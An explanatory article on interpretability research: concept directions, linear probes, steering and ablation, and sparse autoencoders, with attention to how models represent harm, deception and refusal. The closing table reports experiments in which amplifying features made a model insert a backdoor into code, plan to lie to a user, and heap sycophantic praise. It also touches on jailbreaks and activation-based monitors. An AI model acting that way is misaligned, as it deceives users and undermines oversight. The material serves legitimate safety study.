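# High-level concept directions in language models: what sparse autoencoders and activation directions reveal about how models recognise danger

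## What is a concept direction inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers that carry information about the text, such as its language, its grammar, or whether it is a dangerous request. A concept direction is a direction in the space of these lists that researchers can use to measure or change how strongly a concept is present. The concepts of most interest for safety are high-level ones, such as deception, fear, harm and refusal, which two texts can share without having any words in common. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" contains a violent verb but is only about stopping a running program. A filter that looks for the verb would wrongly flag this question, but anything that tracks the high-level concept of harm should not.

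Researchers look for such directions as part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a network's internal numbers to work out what it computes and how.

### From a prompt to an activation

The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here the tokens are roughly "How", "do", "I", "kill", "a", "Python", "process" and "?". It then looks up each token in a table, learned in training, that holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token. At this stage the vector for "kill" is the same as it would be in a crime novel.

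The vectors next pass through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3). Interpretability researchers still use the description of this stage in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

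A layer works in two steps. First, its attention heads copy information from one token's stream into another's. Then a block of neurons, called the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token's stream separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple non-linear function. It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds that vector to the stream.

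In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the example, attention heads at "process" can fetch information from "Python" and "kill", but heads at "kill" cannot fetch information from "process". Only the last position can combine information from the whole question, so researchers who want a single vector per prompt often take it from there. After the final layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a next token, and starts again on the longer text.

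An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. A 50-layer model processing eight tokens produces 400 activations. Each activation has hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

We have no reason to expect any one of those numbers to mean something by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire residual stream, and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it, would change the numbers in the model's activations but not its behaviour. The rotation would preserve the angles between vectors, which is why researchers look for meaning in directions.

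### Reading a concept as a dot product

Under the linear representation hypothesis, models store human-interpretable concepts as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation as the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W₁ is the direction for concept 1, x₁ is how strongly that concept is present, and so on. Working out whether a passage is frightening may take many non-linear steps, but the hypothesis only requires the result to be stored linearly. An early hint came from word vectors in 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

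A concept's strength in an activation is the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction, which is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers, and its direction for fear was (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. If a line from a ghost story produces the activation (2, 1, 3) and a line from a recipe produces (2, 1, −1), the strength of fear is 3.6 for the ghost story and 0.4 for the recipe.

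- Ghost story: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6
- Recipe: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + (−1) × 0.8 = 0.4

A linear probe compares this weighted sum with a cut-off, such as 2. Training on labelled examples sets the weights and the cut-off. Steering changes a concept by adding a multiple of its direction while the model runs. For example, adding twice the fear direction to the recipe gives (3.2, 1, 0.6), which has a weighted sum of 2.4. Ablation removes the direction. Subtracting 3.6 times the fear direction from the ghost story leaves (−0.16, 1, 0.12), which has a weighted sum of zero. The middle number doesn't change because its weight in the fear direction is zero.

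Storing concepts as directions is practical because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the residual stream. It can therefore pick out a linearly stored concept in one step, instead of the several steps a more complicated encoding would need.

A model can store a concept along one direction while a probe reads it best along another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives each concept two vectors, one that the model adds to the activation when the concept is present and one that a probe uses to read it. For example, if a model adds (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy", reading "cat" along its own direction also picks up 0.6 from every happy text. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". So the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best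 one to add when steering, and two researchers can report different directions for the same concept and both be right. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in what they count as the same representation.

### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Neurons were the natural place to look first. The argument from rotation does not apply to them, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect concepts to line up with individual neurons. In image models, researchers found some neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and others, called polysemantic, that respond to several unrelated things. The best-known polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

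Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two results from 2023. Raters at the AI company Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project at OpenAI used a language model to write explanations of neurons and counted about 1.7% of the neurons as interpretable, by its most generous measure.

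Superposition was the leading explanation. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. If directions can overlap slightly, a model can store far more concepts than it has dimensions. The overlaps cause interference, where a concept that is present makes others look faintly present. Interference stays low when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most texts, because two overlapping concepts then rarely occur together.

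Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would learn this trick on its own. They gave very small networks a list of made-up concept strengths, passed the list through a narrower layer, and trained the networks to rebuild the original list. The last step was a rectifier, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When five concepts were always present, a network with two dimensions gave the two most important concepts a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the rectifier never stored more concepts than they had dimensions.

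Three equally important and equally sparse concepts in two dimensions show why the rectifier matters. The best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. If only A is present, reading along B and C gives a false signal of −0.5 each. Because these signals are negative, the rectifier sets them to zero. Interference becomes a problem when concepts occur together.

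| Concepts present, each at strength 1 | Dot products with A, B, C | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers each concept at half strength when two are present, and recovers nothing when all three are, because their directions cancel. In the pentagon, even a single concept causes interference, because neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about +0.31, and a rectifier lets positive values through. The trained networks handled this by subtracting a small constant before the rectifier and lengthening their vectors to make up for the subtraction.

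The triangle also explains the puzzling neurons. If each of the two coordinates is a neuron, the first has the value 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Someone who studied that neuron alone would see it respond to three unrelated concepts.

Garg and colleagues worked out the limits of such packing. If a layer has to store m concepts, of which at most k are present at once, and the next layer must read each with a dot product, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of m but roughly with the square of k. A model can therefore represent a very large number of concepts as long as each text involves few of them. If the next layer could read them with a non-linear method, the number of dimensions would grow only in proportion to k.

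All of this shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what would carry over from toy networks to real ones. Neurons that respond to several concepts do not prove that real networks use superposition, since three concepts on three perpendicular directions would also produce such neurons if the directions were tilted relative to them. Cammarata, who helped find the early examples, now argues that they were misread, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

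### Decodable, used, or basic

"The model has a harm direction" can mean that harm can be decoded from the activations, that the model uses the direction, or that the direction is one of the basic units of the model's computation. People often infer one of these claims from another, although each needs its own evidence.

An accurate probe is nearly enough to show that a concept is decodable, but a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they assign random labels to words and test how well a probe learns them. Even a probe that hasn't just memorised labels shows only that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, notes that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

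To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene on it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the method of Elazar and colleagues, who found a direction with a probe, removed it, and measured how much the model's performance changed. A probe can decode information that the model barely uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke it into the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries ("features") of a large learned dictionary. The experiment ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them, and the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped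 up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe disturbed the probe's reading but flipped 6% of answers, compared with 1% for random features. These results suggest that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model relies on. The shared features also seem to be only part of the mechanism, since removing them left about three-quarters of the answers unchanged.

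It is even harder to show that a direction is a basic unit. Elhage and colleagues point out that "cat", "car" and "cat plus car" are all directions, though the last looks like a mixture of two concepts. A probe could learn the mixture, and steering along it would probably change the output too. The same doubt applies to harm. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, observe that a direction learned from one style of prompt often fails on another. The direction may track something that merely accompanies harm in the training examples, or the model may encode harm differently in different settings. They fitted one shared direction plus a separate correction for each setting. This measured concepts more accurately than standard single directions did when they varied how strongly setting and label were correlated. The result gives some reason to treat a single "harm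 direction" as a useful summary of several related directions.

### Refusal training, jailbreaks and the recognition of danger

A model trained only to predict text will continue a request for dangerous instructions much as it continues any other text. Developers therefore add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model give that help anyway. WildJailbreak, the collection of prompts that Karlekar and colleagues used, contains both direct requests and requests disguised with role-play, hypotheticals or obscure wording, with harmful and harmless examples of each. Without the harmless disguised requests, a probe that responds only to strange phrasing could be mistaken for one that detects harm.

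When a jailbreak succeeds, the output doesn't show why the model complied. The disguise may have kept the activations from registering the request as harmful, or they may have registered it without a refusal following. In the first case, the developer needs to improve recognition, for instance by adding more disguised examples to training. In the second, a monitor could read the warning from the activations with a dot product, whatever the model goes on to write. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that, without extra training, neurons they selected in open-weight models mostly beat keyword or similarity searches at spotting harmful text, but a classifier trained on labelled examples usually did better still.

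Elhage and colleagues' larger hope was to list every concept that a model represents, and so be able to rule out certain behaviour, such as deliberate deception. They expected the list to include deception. A model that has learned about the world from human writing has to represent lying to follow a detective story, so a deception direction is no evidence that the model deceives. They thought a narrower claim was worth aiming for, that nothing representing deceptive behaviour takes part in certain specified computations.

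## How are concept directions found?

Researchers find concept directions in two main ways. They can start from a concept, such as harm, collect texts with and without it, and look for a direction that separates the two groups of activations. Or they can train a sparse autoencoder on a very large set of unlabelled activations and work out afterwards what each of its features responds to.

### Subtracting one average from another

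The simplest method is difference in means. A researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through a model and records one activation per prompt, always at the same layer and usually at the last token. In a model whose activations had only three numbers, four prompts might give these values:

| | Activation |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompt 1 | (1.8, 1.4, 0.3) |
| Harmful prompt 2 | (2.2, 0.6, 0.7) |
| **Harmful average** | (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) |
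| Harmless prompt 1 | (0.4, 0.7, 0.9) |
| Harmless prompt 2 | (0.6, 1.3, 0.1) |
| **Harmless average** | (0.5, 1.0, 0.5) |

The averages differ by (1.5, 0, 0), and scaling this to length 1 gives the direction (1, 0, 0). The second and third numbers vary from prompt to prompt but have the same average in both groups, so their entries in the direction are 0.

To classify a new prompt, the researcher takes the dot product of its activation with the direction. The harmful average scores 2.0 and the harmless average 0.5, so the natural cut-off is the midpoint, 1.25. A prompt with activation (1.6, 0.2, 0.9) scores 1.6 and counts as harmful, while one with activation (0.9, 1.8, 0.4) scores 0.9 and counts as harmless.

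The examples used to find a direction determine what it tracks. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes one method that uses a single pair of contrasting prompts and another that averages the differences over many pairs. With a single pair, the direction includes every difference between the two prompts. Averaging over many pairs cancels accidental differences but not systematic ones, so if all the harmful prompts are longer than the harmless ones, the direction will partly track length.

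Some confounds are harder to spot, such as how often two names occur together. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent the truth of simple statements. "Paris is in France" is true, but its two names also often occur together. A direction learned only from statements like this might track association instead of truth, and would then classify "Paris is not in France" as true. In one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the one that separated true from false negations of those statements. Training on both kinds of statement should reduce the problem, because association goes with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones.

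The choice of token also affects which direction is found. Marks and Tegmark gave a model a short list of statements marked "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a statement for it to judge. They ran it once with "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and once with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto". Using a technique called patching, they then copied one activation at a time from the first run into the second and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". The effect was large at the city's name, at the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt. The activations at the name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer, so Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction at the full stop after the statement. A researcher who always uses the last token may find a direction for what the model is about to write and mistake it for one that tracks what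 the model has recognised.

### Training a linear probe

A linear probe learns its weights from the examples instead of computing them from averages. The usual version, logistic regression, turns an activation x into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until harmful examples get probabilities near 1 and harmless ones get probabilities near 0. The trained weights give a direction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) scales both the weights and the difference in means to length 1 and uses them for steering.

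The two methods can disagree when concept directions overlap. In the earlier example, the model adds (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". If half of the cat texts and half of the other texts are happy, happiness contributes equally to both averages, so the difference in means is exactly (1, 0). Logistic regression moves towards (1, −0.75) instead, because happiness does not affect a text's score along this direction.

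| Text | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Happy | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and happy | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |

Along (1, 0), the gap between the highest text without a cat and the lowest text with one is only 0.4. Along the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, it is 0.8. Marks and Tegmark warn that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model stores a concept for this reason. In their experiments, difference in means classified statements about as accurately as other probes, and the directions it found had more influence on the model's answers. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a logistic regression probe can separate two groups better when the line between their averages is not the direction that best separates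 them. A monitor that only has to detect a concept may therefore do better with a probe, while difference in means is a sensible first choice for steering.

The probe could also be a small neural network, which can pick up patterns that no single direction captures. However, such a probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting what the language model already represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) measures this risk using selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. Linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks and were more selective. Linear probes can still memorise labels, but they have less capacity to do so.

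*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes. It trained one on each layer of a network and found that the classes were easier to separate in deeper layers. Researchers still probe each layer to choose which one to use, but the layer where a concept is easiest to read may not be the one where changing it has the most effect.

### Testing a direction by steering and ablation

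Steering and ablation test whether a direction that separates the examples also affects what the model does. Steering replaces an activation h with h + αd, where d is the direction and α sets the strength. If adding a harm direction makes the model treat a recipe request as dangerous, the direction can produce that response. Ablation removes the direction while the model processes a dangerous request, to test whether the response depends on it.

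The two tests can give different results. If a model stores a concept along two directions and either is enough to produce the behaviour, adding one will have an effect but removing it may not. Steering can also mislead when α is large, since it may push activations far outside their range on ordinary text and change the output simply by disrupting the model. Careful researchers therefore try several values of α, check that unrelated abilities survive, and compare the results with those of a random direction of the same length.

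Even a statistically significant probe can fail such a test. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for a direction that predicts when a model will give in and change its answer. The direction's probe score was 0.632 in one model, 0.710 in a second and 0.778 in a third. Ablating the direction had no effect in the first two models, although 0.632 was well above chance. In the third, ablation reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to tell how high a probe's score must be for ablation to have an effect.

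A direction that passes a steering test may not be the only one that would. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the difference in means with the direction along which activations vary most. For sentiment in a Llama model, the two directions were about 123 degrees apart, yet steering with either had statistically the same effect. The differences in effect were small for every trait and model tested. Two directions that steer weakly would also give similar results, so the comparison is most informative where both clearly change the output.

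### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels

Unlike all these methods, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need someone to name the concept first. It builds on what *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as decades of work on sparse coding, a way of describing data as combinations of a few elements from a large set. Two papers from 2023 did much to establish SAEs for language models: *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, and *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues. Both assume superposition, so training must find a dictionary with more vectors than the activation has dimensions, and the SAE must then identify which few of them are present in each activation.

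An SAE processes an activation x in three steps:

1. The encoder takes the dot product of x with one vector per feature and adds a constant, called a bias, to each result.
2. A non-linear function decides which features are active. In the original version this is a rectifier, or ReLU.
3. The decoder multiplies each active feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation.

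In symbols, with f for the feature strengths and x̂ for the rebuilt activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active feature and is scaled by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild each activation using a little of every feature, and individual features might not represent anything specific.

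Here is one pass through a very small SAE, with three features for a two-dimensional activation. The feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.7, −0.7). The encoder uses the same vectors, as in Cunningham and colleagues' SAEs. Each feature has a bias of −0.2, and the decoder has no bias. The activation is x = (0.9, 0.1).

| Feature direction | Dot product with x | After the bias | Feature strength |
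|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| (−0.7, −0.7) | −0.7 | −0.9 | 0 |

Only the first feature fires, so the rebuilt activation is 0.7 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0). It differs from the original by 0.2 in the first number and 0.1 in the second, which gives a squared error of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the loss is 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.12.

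Training repeats this over a huge number of activations, adjusting the vectors and biases slightly each time to lower the loss. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations. They also had to prevent the SAE from avoiding the penalty by making every feature strength tiny and every direction very long. The usual solution is to fix each direction's length at 1.

### Shrinkage, TopK and JumpReLU

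In the example, the activation has 0.9 of the first feature, but the SAE outputs 0.7. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) calls this systematic underestimation shrinkage. Part of it comes from the bias, which keeps the weak second feature from firing but also lowers the first. The penalty also causes shrinkage. Even if the SAE could choose any strength f for the first feature, the loss would be (0.9 − f)² + 0.01 + 0.1f, which is lowest at f = 0.85.

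The remedy is to choose which features are active without lowering their values. Gated SAEs use one part of the encoder to choose the active features and another to estimate their strengths, and apply the penalty only to the first part. TopK SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero. They need no penalty because k limits the number of active features. JumpReLU SAEs, introduced by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *Jumping Ahead*, give each feature a threshold and set any value below it to zero, leaving higher values unchanged.

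| Rule | Feature strengths | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU without bias | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 |
| ReLU with bias −0.2 | 0.7, 0, 0 | (0.7, 0) | 0.05 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 0.9, 0, 0 | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.2 | 0.9, 0, 0 | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 |

TopK uses the same number of features for every token, however complicated the text is. JumpReLU lets the number vary but is harder to train. Its penalty counts the active features, and a tiny change to a threshold usually leaves that count the same, so training gets no signal about which way to move the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* solves this by using values close to the threshold to estimate how the average loss would change if the threshold moved.

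JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B more accurately than Gated SAEs with the same number of active features, and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs. Randomly chosen features from all three were about equally interpretable in evaluations by people and language models. Better reconstruction is useful but does not guarantee more meaningful features. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single feature, even though the features would explain nothing.

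Large dictionaries also waste capacity on dead features, which stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die without precautions. They started the encoder with the same vectors as the decoder and added a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct some of the remaining error. With these changes, only 7% of features were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

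### Giving features labels

A trained SAE produces numbered features without names. To label a feature, people or language models look at texts that activate it strongly and briefly describe what those texts have in common. They can then test the label against new texts and against the feature's effect on the model's output. That effect is a good independent check because the SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them.

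Bricken and colleagues tested several features this way in a one-layer model with 512 neurons. One feature responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were Arabic, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When Bricken and colleagues held features at high values while the model wrote, the output matched the features' labels. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature for apostrophes in a small model, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict the "s" that follows in words such as "let's".

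An SAE might find patterns in text that have nothing to do with what the model has learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the scrambled model's activations. Many of the new SAE's features responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. So the original SAE's richer features must depend at least partly on what the model learned.

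*Towards Monosemanticity* focuses on the Arabic feature and a few others because they were easy to test. To see how typical these were, one author rated the interpretability of a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The ratings covered the whole range of activation strengths, because a neuron that responds to several things can seem to have one meaning when people see only its strongest examples. The median feature scored 12 out of 14, and the median neuron scored 0.

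Rating by hand is too slow for millions of features, so most researchers now use language models. One model writes a label from example texts, and a model given only the label predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each token of new text. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual responses. Cunningham and colleagues published results for the first five features in one dictionary, without picking them for quality. The label "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so it was useless for prediction. On average, SAE features scored higher than neurons, random directions and directions from older statistical methods, but the advantage nearly disappeared in the final layer.

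Predicting exact activation strengths takes a lot of compute, so newer tests use simpler tasks. *Group-SAE* (2024) describes two. In detection, a model reads the label and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model identifies the tokens that activate the feature. The choice of examples also affects the label. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) showed the labelling model 40 passages for each feature, four from each of ten levels of activation strength, so that the label would have to fit weak activations too.

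Automated scores for feature labels can be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well for this feature, even though it is too broad. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that, on stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of the small model GPT-2, a simple rule that did not use the label reached 96.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 83.8% for language models that were given the label. The rule relied on regularities in how the test items were built. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a label is accurate, although the study does not show that published rankings of features are wrong.

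### Transcoders, crosscoders and public dictionaries

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model but not how the next step changes it. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input using a small number of active features, so its features describe what the MLP does. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, transcoder features scored higher than SAE features on detection and fuzzing. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers or for two models, which helps researchers follow a concept across layers or compare a model before and after further training.

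Few researchers need to train a dictionary, because several groups have published large collections of trained ones. Gemma Scope covers every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B models and selected layers of the 27B model, and Llama Scope covers every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, covers every layer of seven models. Its dictionaries have about 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer, with either 50 or 100 active at a time.

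Collections of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often include several versions for the same layer because SAEs that use fewer features per token reconstruct the activations less accurately. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this for two Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. The one with about 38 active features per token left 23% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and the one with about 76 left 19%.

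The features in a dictionary can also depend on which version of the model it was trained on. Six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models, which have not had refusal training, so their dictionaries may lack features involved in refusal. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the assistant versions of three Qwen3 models.

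### Features for a whole turn of conversation

Ordinary SAEs process one token at a time. With 128 active features per token, a 500-token answer produces 64,000 feature activations, many of them for punctuation or particular words. A property such as a hostile tone or a false claim may not belong to any single token. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) observe in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs often recover only "token-specific, noisy, or highly local concepts". Their method encourages some features to respond similarly to neighbouring tokens.

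Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) used a simpler method in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each user or assistant turn of a conversation, and trained an ordinary SAE on the averages. Suppose a turn has three tokens with the activations (2, 3), (2, −2) and (2, −1). The average is (2, 0). Averaging keeps the first number because it is the same throughout the turn, while the second changes from token to token and cancels out. Averaging should therefore preserve topic and style better than details of individual words.

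They trained the SAE on about 1.6 million turns of real conversations, using activations from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. In one test case, the assistant had to give the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9, and answered 95 (the correct answer is 88). Among the turn-averaged features that fired was one labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The ordinary SAE's top features covered digits and arithmetic but not the mistake. This was an example chosen to show the contrast, so Der and colleagues also compared the methods on 2,000 turns, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge:

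- **Identifying a turn.** Claude read the labels of a turn's active features and had to pick that turn out of ten. It succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with the best list of ordinary ones.
- **Describing a turn.** Claude compared two lists of labels with a summary of the turn and chose the more complete one. Turn-averaged features won 87.9% of comparisons on average, and 79.7% against their strongest competitor.

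The results fit the method, because unusual words are the easiest way to recognise a text and averaging removes them. The advantage in describing turns is less certain, because the same language model wrote the labels and the summaries and judged how well they matched. Turn-averaged features also scored highest on a measure of text similarity that needed no judge, but by a small margin (0.663 against 0.647 for the better ordinary list). Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents the work as preliminary.

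The method could help detect jailbreaks that develop over many messages. In a 14-turn conversation where the assistant first refused, then complied, and finally produced repetitive text, a feature labelled "Jailbreak prompts attempting to override AI safety rules" was active in the turn-averaged SAE. Der and colleagues found no specific feature for such prompts in the ordinary SAE. But averaging is less suited to brief signals. If a concept appears at only one token of a 500-token turn, its strength in the average is 1/500 of its strength at that token.

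### What each route needs and what it can miss

Difference in means and linear probes require a chosen concept and a fairly small number of good examples. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets had only 354 statements. The calculation takes little compute, and the researcher knows from the start what the direction is supposed to measure. But these methods can't find a concept that nobody thought to look for, and they will pick up anything that reliably accompanies the labels, such as length or word association.

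SAEs need no labels but do need enormous numbers of activations. They can find concepts that no one was looking for, such as wrong answers to number puzzles, but they can also miss a concept or spread it over several features. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature did not fire on the common prefix "al-", because a different feature responded to it. A monitor that used only a feature labelled "harm" could have similar gaps. The dictionary also misses some of what a model does. Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to the one-layer model's predictions.

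Researchers often combine the two routes. A common way to choose a feature for steering, described in *Qwen-Scope*, is to compare each feature's average strength on texts with and without the concept. This applies difference in means to features instead of the raw numbers, so it again requires good examples. When a Qwen model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into an answer to an English prompt, the developers instead ranked the active features by strength and found one for Chinese text. The mixing stopped when they suppressed it.

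*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* reports that SAEs have not shown a clear advantage for steering towards an already known concept. Researchers at Google DeepMind got mixed results in 2024 when they used an SAE to break existing steering directions for GPT-2 XL into features. A single feature worked better than the original direction for anger. The researchers could interpret only part of the wedding direction, and the version rebuilt from features steered slightly worse.

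## Which high-level concepts have been found?

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found features in a single-layer model, including one for Arabic script. It was unclear whether SAEs would work on a commercial model or find anything more abstract than a script. Researchers have since reported directions for deception, flattery, malice, fear and many kinds of harmful content. A direction represents a high-level concept if it responds to the same idea across different wordings, languages or media. Testing whether it also affects what the model does usually takes a steering experiment.

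### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three used the residual stream halfway through the model, where the researchers expected to find abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, which left roughly 12 million in use.

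One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation in each one. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers fixed the feature's strength at ten times its observed maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

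A feature for errors in code shows more clearly what a concept covers. It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python and on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It also fired on division by zero, which is not a spelling error. Raising the feature's activation on correct code made the model predict an error message. Lowering it on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug.

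Some of the features represent concepts that matter for safety:

| Feature | What activates it | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Code with security flaws; images of people bypassing security measures | The model wrote code with a memory bug |
| Backdoors | Discussions of hidden access to software; images of hidden cameras | The model wrote a backdoor into its code |
| Secrecy | Text about people keeping things quiet | The model planned to lie to the user |
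| Sycophantic praise | Flattery of rulers and masters | The model lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented a common saying |
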